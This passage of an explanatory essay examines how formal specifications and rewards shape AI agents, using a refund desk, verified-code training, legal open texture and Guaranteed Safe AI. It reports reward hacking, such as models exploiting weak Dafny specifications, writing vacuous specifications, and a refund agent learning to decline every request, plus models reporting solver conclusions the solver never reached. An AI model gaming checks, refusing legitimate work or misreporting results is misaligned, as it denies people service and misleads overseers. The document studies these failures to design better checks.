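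Robots and servers may run indefinitely, so there is no final step at which to give the reward. Training methods instead give rewards along the way, usually with a *discount*, which makes a reward worth less the later it arrives. Discounting can change which behaviour is best. For the goal F *refund* with a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a careful agent that always pays after three steps receives 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. A hasty agent that tries to pay immediately but succeeds only 85% of the time receives 0.85 on average, so training favours it, although the careful agent satisfies the formula more often. With a factor of 0.99, the careful agent receives 0.97 and training favours it instead, but a careful agent that took long enough would still receive less than the hasty one.

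In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Alur and colleagues prove that discounted rewards can't express every temporal formula in a given environment, even if the reward depends on an internal state like an automaton's. They also show that no *robust* translation into discounted rewards exists even for the basic goals of avoiding a bad state or reaching a good one. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) reviews earlier methods that translate formulas through automata. The translations match the original formula only in the limit of certain settings, such as a discount factor approaching 1, and no training run can reach that limit.

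In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021), Yang, Littman and Carbin proved that a learner can guarantee a nearly optimal result with high probability after a limited number of trials if and only if the formula's truth is settled within a fixed number of steps. The rule "never make an error" doesn't meet this condition, and however many trials the learner makes, an action's failures could be too rare to show up in them. For example, an action that fails once in a million steps will almost certainly look perfect in a thousand trials, but it is certain to fail at some point in an endless run.

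The guarantee applies to a refund agent with a limit of 30 turns, because every formula is settled by turn 30. It is still mostly theoretical for a language model, because the number of trials needed grows with the number of possible situations, and nearly every conversation history is a new situation.

### What training finds in a weak specification

Learnability guarantees apply to the formula as written, so an agent can learn the formula perfectly and miss the purpose. Amster and colleagues give the example of a request to sort a list. If the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, just as an empty list satisfied the one-way specification for common elements. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

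The earlier refund specification has the same defect. It bans payment before verification and requires an answer to every request, so an agent can satisfy it by immediately declining every request. Few people would design such an agent, but training could easily produce one, because refusing is simpler than checking an order and earns the full reward.

The shop could add a rule that every eligible request must end in a refund. But if *eligible* becomes true only when the agent looks up the order, the agent can avoid the obligation by never looking it up. The checker should therefore read eligibility directly from the order database. In general, a reward shouldn't depend on facts that the agent can suppress or invent.

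Several groups have observed this kind of exploitation. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained models to write verified Dafny programs. The share that earned the reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but Tan found on inspection that models were exploiting weak specifications instead of solving the intended problems. Tan removed the underspecified and vulnerable tasks and let the model revise its work over several turns. The pass rate then rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. Because both the tasks and the method changed, the difference between 58.1% and 31.1% doesn't measure how much of the first result was exploitation.

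A model that writes the specification itself can earn reward more easily, by making the specification weak. *Re:Form* (2025) rewarded a model for specifications that were consistent with given code, and the model learned to write weak ones that the verifier accepts trivially. It then added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a trusted reference. *SpecRL* (2026) gives no reward for empty conditions such as "ensures true". Without that rule, an empty condition that verifies could score higher than a meaningful one that fails, and the model might learn to write only empty conditions. Completeness measures based on altered outputs can also catch conditions that are weak but not empty, such as "the output is in order", which a fixed list of banned conditions would miss.

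Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, fix the specification in advance and give partial credit for the share of the proof that the model completes. A separate audit compares the submitted specification with the original and looks for statements that the model assumed instead of proving. The scores make cheating unprofitable:

| Submission | Score |
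|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Verifies only because the model changed the specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Assumes something it had to prove | −2 or lower |

On Dafny programs held out from training, the share of verified solutions rose from 66.1% to 93.5%, compared with 71.0% for a model trained on a simple pass-or-fail reward. That comparison shows the value of partial credit, but not how much cheating the audit prevented. The audit also protects only the wording of the specification. If the original said only "the output is in order", the program that returns an empty list would earn the top score without cheating.

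### Checks that training doesn't reward

Before training starts, a team can test each specification by having a model write the simplest program that satisfies it. If a program that ignores its input passes, the specification needs to be tightened. *AlphaVerus* (2024), a system that improves by reusing the verified programs it produces, also puts them through a critique stage instead of relying on the verifier alone.

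Some exploits appear only after training, so the team also needs checks that are not used in the reward. Ma and colleagues used such a check in a second experiment, on changes to widely used Python projects. Their model learned to produce a verified program for 100% of held-out tasks, up from 56.3%. In a version of the task where it also had to change the project's real code, its changes passed the project's own withheld tests 72.5% of the time, up from 59.6%. More than a quarter of the real problems remained unsolved despite the perfect verification rate because the proof covers a separate model of the required behaviour, not the changed code.

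A refund desk could reward the agent for following its ordering rules and track the share of eligible customers who get refunds, without including that share in the reward. If compliance rises while the share falls, the agent is probably satisfying the rules by refusing refunds. The managers should also read a sample of the highest-scoring sessions, because exploits look like successes in the statistics. They can add each exploit they find to the labelled runs.

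The team also needs to repeat the earlier tests of the specification, because training changes the outputs the specification has to judge. A rule that applied in a third of sessions before training may hardly ever apply afterwards if the agent has learned to avoid the condition that triggers it. A new vacuity test would reveal this. The trained agent's mistakes can serve as altered outputs in a new completeness test. Once the team has used the held-out check to choose between trained versions, it needs a new one.

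## How much of a purpose a specification can capture

Several writers have argued that some gaps in a specification will always remain, even though a team can find and close gaps by testing its formulas, questioning its managers and keeping some checks out of training. De Millo, Perlis and Lipton (1979) opened an attack on program verification with a question from the logician J. Barkley Rosser to anyone who replaces a vague intuition with a precise definition: "How do you intend to show that they are the same?" A proof cannot show this, because both the definition and the intuition would have to be written down first.

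Arguments of this kind can count against either a specification's completeness (whether it rejects every incorrect output) or its soundness (whether it accepts every correct one). An output that passes an incomplete specification may still be incorrect, and an output that an unsound specification rejects may be correct.

### The model behind the specification

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar's signals. The people assessing the threat doubted the report because the system was new, international tension was fairly low and Khrushchev was in New York. Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) argues that a proof that the warning program was correct would not have prevented the alarm. Such a proof shows that a program satisfies its specification, but the program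 and the specification rely on the same model of the world. The designers had not thought of the moon, so their specification would probably have omitted it too. Smith wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

In a column that egdaylight quotes, Nancy Leveson, who writes on software safety, said that virtually all accidents involving software "stem from unsafe requirements".

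The refund desk's model consists of its propositions and the assumptions that connect them to facts. Those assumptions are the domain knowledge in Zave and Jackson's condition. The model omits the thief in Ana's mailbox, just as the missile-warning system's model in Smith's example omitted the moon. Testing the agent on simulated customers might not reveal the thief either because, as Smith points out, a simulation is also built from a model, so it tests the program against the model without testing the model.

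But Smith's argument applies to people as much as to programs, as Smith says. All reasoning uses partial models, and a manager who reads transcripts sees only what the transcripts contain. The people who assessed the Thule alarm did better because they had information from outside the warning system. A shop can do the same by keeping a source of evidence that doesn't depend on the formula's assumptions, such as complaints from customers whose refunds went to someone else.

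Smith expects modelling to work best in what the computer scientist Terry Winograd called "systematic domains", where the relevant objects and relationships are clear in advance. Smith gives warehouse inventories and flight paths into airports as examples, and contrasts them with negotiations and teaching. A refund desk is partly systematic. The shop's records show orders, payments and approvals, but not whether a customer has understood a refusal.

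### Cases the authors did not foresee

Even an accurate model of current cases leaves future cases undecided. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Suppose a rule bans vehicles from a park. A motor car is plainly a vehicle, but roller skates and a child's electric toy car are doubtful. Hart called this feature of rules *open texture*. He thought it came not only from loose wording but also from lawmakers' inability to foresee every combination of facts, which means they haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. The lawmakers who banned vehicles had chosen quiet over cars but hadn't decided whether quiet mattered more than children's toys. Better wording couldn't have captured a decision they hadn't made, so someone has to make it when a child brings a toy car to the park.

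In the debate over a rule banning vehicles from a park, Lon Fuller objected that purpose matters even in cases that look clear. He imagined a group of patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial (Schauer, 2008, *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*). The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out.

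One of these difficulties arises in labeling the facts, the other in the formula itself. Suppose the shop refunds only unopened items, G(*refund* → *unopened*), and a customer has cut open the postal carton but not the box inside. The formula is exact, but whoever labels the facts must decide whether *unopened* is true. Suppose instead that the shop pays refunds only within 30 days, and on day 40 the manufacturer recalls a kettle because it catches fire. The facts are clear and the formula forbids the refund, but few managers would want to refuse it.

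Having the agent escalate whenever the labeller answers "unclear" works for the carton, because the labeller is unsure of a fact, but not for the kettle, where nothing looks doubtful until somebody considers the result. For cases like the kettle, the shop needs a way for customers to appeal and managers who read a sample of the refusals.

Hart thought fixed rules work well where one feature of a case almost always outweighs the others. The law can forbid killing, for example, because the exceptions are few and lawmakers can list them. Where many features compete, the law uses a standard such as "reasonable care" and lets courts decide what it requires. Paying a stranger is closer to the first type, because a shop would have almost no reason to do it, while "fair compensation for a late delivery" is closer to the second. Before writing a formula, a team could ask its managers for every circumstance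 in which they would want an exception. If the list is short and stops growing, the rule is a good candidate for a formula.

A shop may also enforce a rule even where it works badly. Schauer (2011), in *On the Open Texture of Law*, argues that Hart was mistaken to treat legal rules as necessarily *defeasible*, meaning open to exceptions not stated in advance. A shop that refuses the day-40 refund makes its policy predictable and gives its staff less to argue about. If the managers knowingly accept some bad refusals in return, predictability is part of their purpose, and the formula captures it.

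### What people leave unsaid

People also leave out requirements that seem too obvious to mention. Smith gives the example of a program that factors a number C, with the specification A × B = C. For 14, a program can satisfy this by returning 1 and 14. If the specification also rules out 1 as a factor, the program can return −1 and −14. Requiring both factors to be greater than 1 leaves only 2 and 7, but then no output is correct for 13, so the specification also has to define which inputs are allowed.

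Ordinary objects are even harder to specify fully. A contract for a refrigerator might specify its temperature, power, cost and volume, but Smith points out that the buyer also expects it not to fling projectiles when the door opens. Omitting that requirement makes the specification incomplete. The specification is also unsound, because it doesn't state that the temperature limit stops applying if the owner puts a running toaster inside.

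Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, measured how often legal conclusions depend on unstated premises. They used ContractNLI, which pairs passages from 607 real confidentiality agreements with statements about them. The original labels reflect how people interpret contracts. They relabelled a sample by strict logic as *entailed*, *contradicted* or *neutral*, which correspond to the verdicts valid, invalid and satisfiable in AWS's service.

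Under these definitions, 71 entailments and 18 contradictions became neutral, while 18 neutral pairs became entailments or contradictions. The published totals, which cover 500 pairs although the text gives 400, imply that about a third of the original entailments did not follow from the passage alone. In one pair, the passage requires the recipient to use information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed", and the statement forbids using it for purposes other than those stated in the agreement. The statement follows from the passage only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure.

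Some of the new labels are debatable. One passage covers information regardless of the "way or form" of disclosure, which surely includes speech, yet the researchers gave a neutral label to the statement that confidential information may include spoken information. Two annotators agreed on 81% of pairs and disagreed mainly about whether a statement followed from the passage or needed an extra assumption, so even careful readers can't always tell which premises they are adding.

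The researchers then compared the models' direct judgements of the pairs with the results the solver Z3 produced from the models' translations. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, neutral pairs wrongly judged as entailed made up 20.3% of all cases under direct judgement and 3.9% with Z3, and overall accuracy rose from 63.1% to 74.5%. With the other four models, however, Z3 was less accurate than direct judgement because many translations were wrong or would not run.

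Claude was most accurate, at 83.0%, when it read the formulas and reported what the solver would conclude. But all five models sometimes reported a conclusion that the solver did not reach from the same formulas, which Wang and colleagues call "scope laundering". This happened at rates from 15.3% to 52.5%, so a company that wants a solver's guarantee has to run the solver.

They also propose that when a conclusion doesn't follow, a program could search for the smallest set of extra premises that would make it follow, which a lawyer could then accept or reject. Suppose a shop's policy allows returns of unused items within 30 days, and its chatbot tells a customer that shoes tried on at home qualify. The solver can't derive this from the policy alone, but it can with the added premise that trying shoes on at home doesn't count as use. A manager can decide in a few seconds whether to accept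 that premise, and the decision settles later cases too.

This technique finds missing premises because their absence blocks a conclusion. But when a requirement is missing from a monitor that looks for violations, the monitor accepts more outputs and raises no alert. People tend to discover such requirements only when they see an output they dislike. Bhat and colleagues got most of their improvement on telephone support from rules they found by studying runs.

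According to *The Specification Spectrum*, programmers who write code themselves develop a specification in their heads as they go. Handing the work to an AI system may remove this occasion for working out what the program should do. The essay adds that for a messy real application, a full formal specification is often longer and harder to write than the program.

### When one action fits two purposes

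Some purposes restrict why an agent may act. A hospital may let its staff share medical records only for treatment, and a shop may let its agent open a customer's purchase history only to settle a refund. A temporal formula can specify when the agent may open the history, but not for what purpose. *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) addresses this by proposing that an action is for a purpose if it belongs to a plan for achieving that purpose as well as possible.

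One approach represents the situation as a *Markov decision process*, a model that lists the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability of each outcome, and a discounted reward that measures how well an action serves the purpose. An auditor works out the best plans for the permitted purpose, excluding any with unnecessary steps. If none of those plans could have produced the recorded actions, the person acted at least partly for some other purpose.

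Their main example is a physician who takes an X-ray and may send it to a private practice that the physician owns. The X-ray is clear enough for a diagnosis 90% of the time. Otherwise the physician has to send it, and the practice's test leads to a diagnosis 80% of the time. A diagnosis is worth 12 for the purpose of treatment, and a referral is worth 9 for the purpose of profit. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the choices have these values:

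| X-ray | Choice | Value for treatment | Value for profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Diagnose at once | **12** | 0 |
| Clear | Send it first | 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 | **9** |
| Unclear | Send it | 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64 | **9** |
| Unclear | Stop | 0 | 0 |

If the record shows that the physician sent a clear X-ray, the auditor has found a violation, because a physician planning for treatment would have gone straight to the diagnosis. If the X-ray was unclear, sending it is the best choice for both purposes, so the record can't show which one the physician had.

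Tschantz and colleagues go further and write that the same complete strategy is optimal for both purposes. With the rewards they give, it isn't, because a physician who wanted only profit would send the clear X-rays too. That difference helps the auditor, since ten patients will almost certainly include one with a clear X-ray. But a physician who wants the fee and is careful to send only unclear X-rays will leave the same record as a conscientious one, however many patients the auditor examines.

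The definition matches how most people use the word. In a survey, 187 people judged whether a hospital case worker who shared a patient's record had obeyed a rule that allowed sharing only for treatment. When the worker had planned to treat the patient but the treatment failed, 95% said the worker had obeyed the rule. When the worker had planned only to cut costs but the treatment succeeded, 71% said the worker had broken it. The descriptions stated the plan outright, which may have prompted people to judge by it.

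A log can therefore reveal some wrong purposes, but it can't prove that an agent's purpose is the right one. This limit hardly matters for much of a refund agent's work. Tschantz and colleagues point out that someone whose actions fit the permitted purpose is doing the right things, even if for the wrong reasons. A hidden purpose matters when it would lead to different actions in a case that hasn't come up yet.

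Suppose a shop's AI agent often suggests an exchange instead of a refund, which could serve either the customer or the shop's sales. To find out which, the shop can run the agent on test sessions in which an exchange is plainly worse for the customer and see what it suggests. This is good evidence only if the agent behaves in tests as it does with customers.

The method is also hard to apply in practice because it requires a model of everything the person could have done and assumes that they plan perfectly. A clumsy but honest attempt at treatment can look like a violation, so the check isn't sound for real people, and the same would apply to language models. In *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing later extended the definition from actions to the use of information, again through planning.

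### What a partial specification is good for

Partial specifications are still useful despite these arguments. In the study that Lahiri reports, language models wrote postconditions from descriptions in ordinary language, and these caught one in eight real Java bugs. Daikon, an established tool that infers conditions from a program's runs, missed some of the same bugs. It can treat a bug as normal behaviour if the bug is present in those runs, whereas a condition written from the description can contradict the code.

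Seven out of eight bugs still got through, so a program that passes such checks may well be wrong. Catching one in eight is still useful if a model can write the conditions automatically and they seldom reject correct behaviour. A refund desk can catch more errors by choosing conditions that cover many kinds of failure. The formula G(*refunded* ≤ *paid*), applied to each order, means that the total refunded never exceeds what the customer paid. Checking it catches some double payments, misread amounts and currency errors without anyone having to foresee how they would happen.

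Writing specifications also exposes problems before any output exists. Smith criticizes the word "correctness" but grants that attempting a proof forces authors to state their model explicitly and often reveals bugs. Vetting Ryanair's refund rules, for instance, exposed unclear wording in the policy.

When people create a purpose by agreeing on rules, the rules capture nearly all of it. The main job of the network parsers that Lahiri describes is to accept exactly the messages that a published standard allows, so a formal version of the standard covers nearly all of their purpose. Similarly, Hart noticed that it doesn't matter which side of the road people drive on, as long as everyone can identify the right one.

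### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, hope to go far beyond partial checks and obtain strong safety guarantees for AI systems, including highly autonomous ones and those in safety-critical settings. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) summarises the three parts of the design. A *world model* predicts the results of a given output. A *safety specification* states which results are acceptable. A *verifier* checks, relative to the world model, that the output meets the specification within stated bounds. The AI system would act on the world only through this arrangement.

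*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) objects that proofs concern symbols, and that nobody can model the most serious threats accurately enough for a proof to establish much about them. The engineers of the Perseverance Mars lander used formal verification to rule out certain faults in its software, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. If each failure had a single cause, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

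Biology is much harder to model than a landing. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one minimal cell's life, while a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds likened the biology needed for such proofs to a thousand years of progress. Dickson adds that the specification itself can be a problem. A rule against misinformation can't simply ban false statements, because a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

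Supporters reply that Dickson attacks a stronger claim than they make. One commenter on Dickson's essay pointed out that the proposals address narrower questions, such as whether a DNA synthesiser can produce listed pathogens. Martinez Suñe noted that a specification may set a limit on the probability of harm, so the approach doesn't require a failure rate of zero.

Ammann answers the objection about models with a *sound overapproximation*, a model that allows everything that could happen and possibly more. Such a model might specify only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. That limit can be true without being exact, and it is enough to prove that a part that melts at 80 degrees won't melt. A runtime monitor would compare the model's predictions with events and switch to a safer backup system if they diverged.

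But a model that allows too much can't be used to prove anything. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Another, discussing the same essay, called it "risible" to claim that sound approximations could be both feasible and non-vacuous.

The refund desk shows where each side is right. Suppose we model the customer as someone who may type anything. If the payment tool itself requires a valid approval for any refund above $100, a verifier can prove, even with this crude model, that no message gets around the rule. Now suppose the specification forbids replies that mislead a customer. If the model allows a customer to believe anything after any reply, the verifier can't certify any reply. A useful proof would need limits on how people interpret messages, and nobody has limits that are both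 reliable and tight.

Ammann claims that the approach deserves serious investment, not that it will succeed. In early 2025, one supporter conceded that there were no compelling demonstrations yet and said that projects funded by ARIA, a British research agency, would test the approach. By 2026, researchers had working versions of some components for narrow tasks. Kamath and colleagues had built a monitor for tool calls, and Ma and colleagues had trained a model to write verified programs. In both cases, the checker can read the relevant part of the world directly, as a log, a database or program text. According to *The Specification Spectrum*, several projects that have benefited from verification in Lean run to tens of thousands of lines, but they still have to exchange data with unverified software. Better proof tools help with all of this, but they don't supply the models of people and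 biology on which the larger guarantees depend.

### Sorting purposes by how much a formula can state

The arguments about limits are stronger for some purposes than for others. The estimates in this table are judgements, and a particular shop's records or policy could raise or lower the estimate for a purpose.

| Kind of purpose | Example at a refund desk | How much a formula can state | Main reason |
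|---|---|---|---|
| Conform to a published format | Payment files that the bank's system accepts | Nearly all | The rules define the purpose |
| Keep to an order, permission or limit | Verify identity before paying | Most | Exceptions are few, and logs record the steps |
| Reach a state that a database records | The right sum goes to the original card | Most | The result is checkable if the records match reality |
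| Apply a policy with general terms | Refund "unused" items | The clear cases | New cases require a decision |
| Affect people or surroundings in a certain way | Customers understand why the shop refused | Substitutes, such as "the reply gives a reason" | No adequate model of the effect |
| Act only for a permitted reason | Open the purchase history only to settle the refund | Some violations | One action can fit two purposes |
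| Satisfy a taste that people recognise on sight | Replies that "sound like us" | Little | People find the requirements by seeing results |

Work on privacy law gives evidence of the gap between the second row and the sixth. *Privacy through Accountability* reports a complete formalisation of the HIPAA Privacy Rule, which governs medical records in the United States. An algorithm automatically checks logs against parts of the rule, such as conditions about time, and leaves the parts about purposes and beliefs in a "residual policy" that an auditor has to check by other means. So even when an entire law is written in logic, logs may not be enough to decide whether all of it was followed.

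A single sentence can belong in several rows. "Settle refund requests fairly and under our policy" includes an order of steps, a correct payment, general terms such as "unused", and fairness, which depends partly on how the shop treats similar customers. The shop could state that part of fairness as a limit on the difference in refund rates between two groups of customers. It would first have to decide which customers count as similar, since a formula can only record that decision.

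The top rows can also get too much attention because they are the easiest to formalise. A shop might write 40 formulas about steps and payments but none about whether its refusals make sense. Those formulas would capture most of its rules, but they may capture much less than half of the purpose if the managers set up the desk mainly to keep customers' trust.
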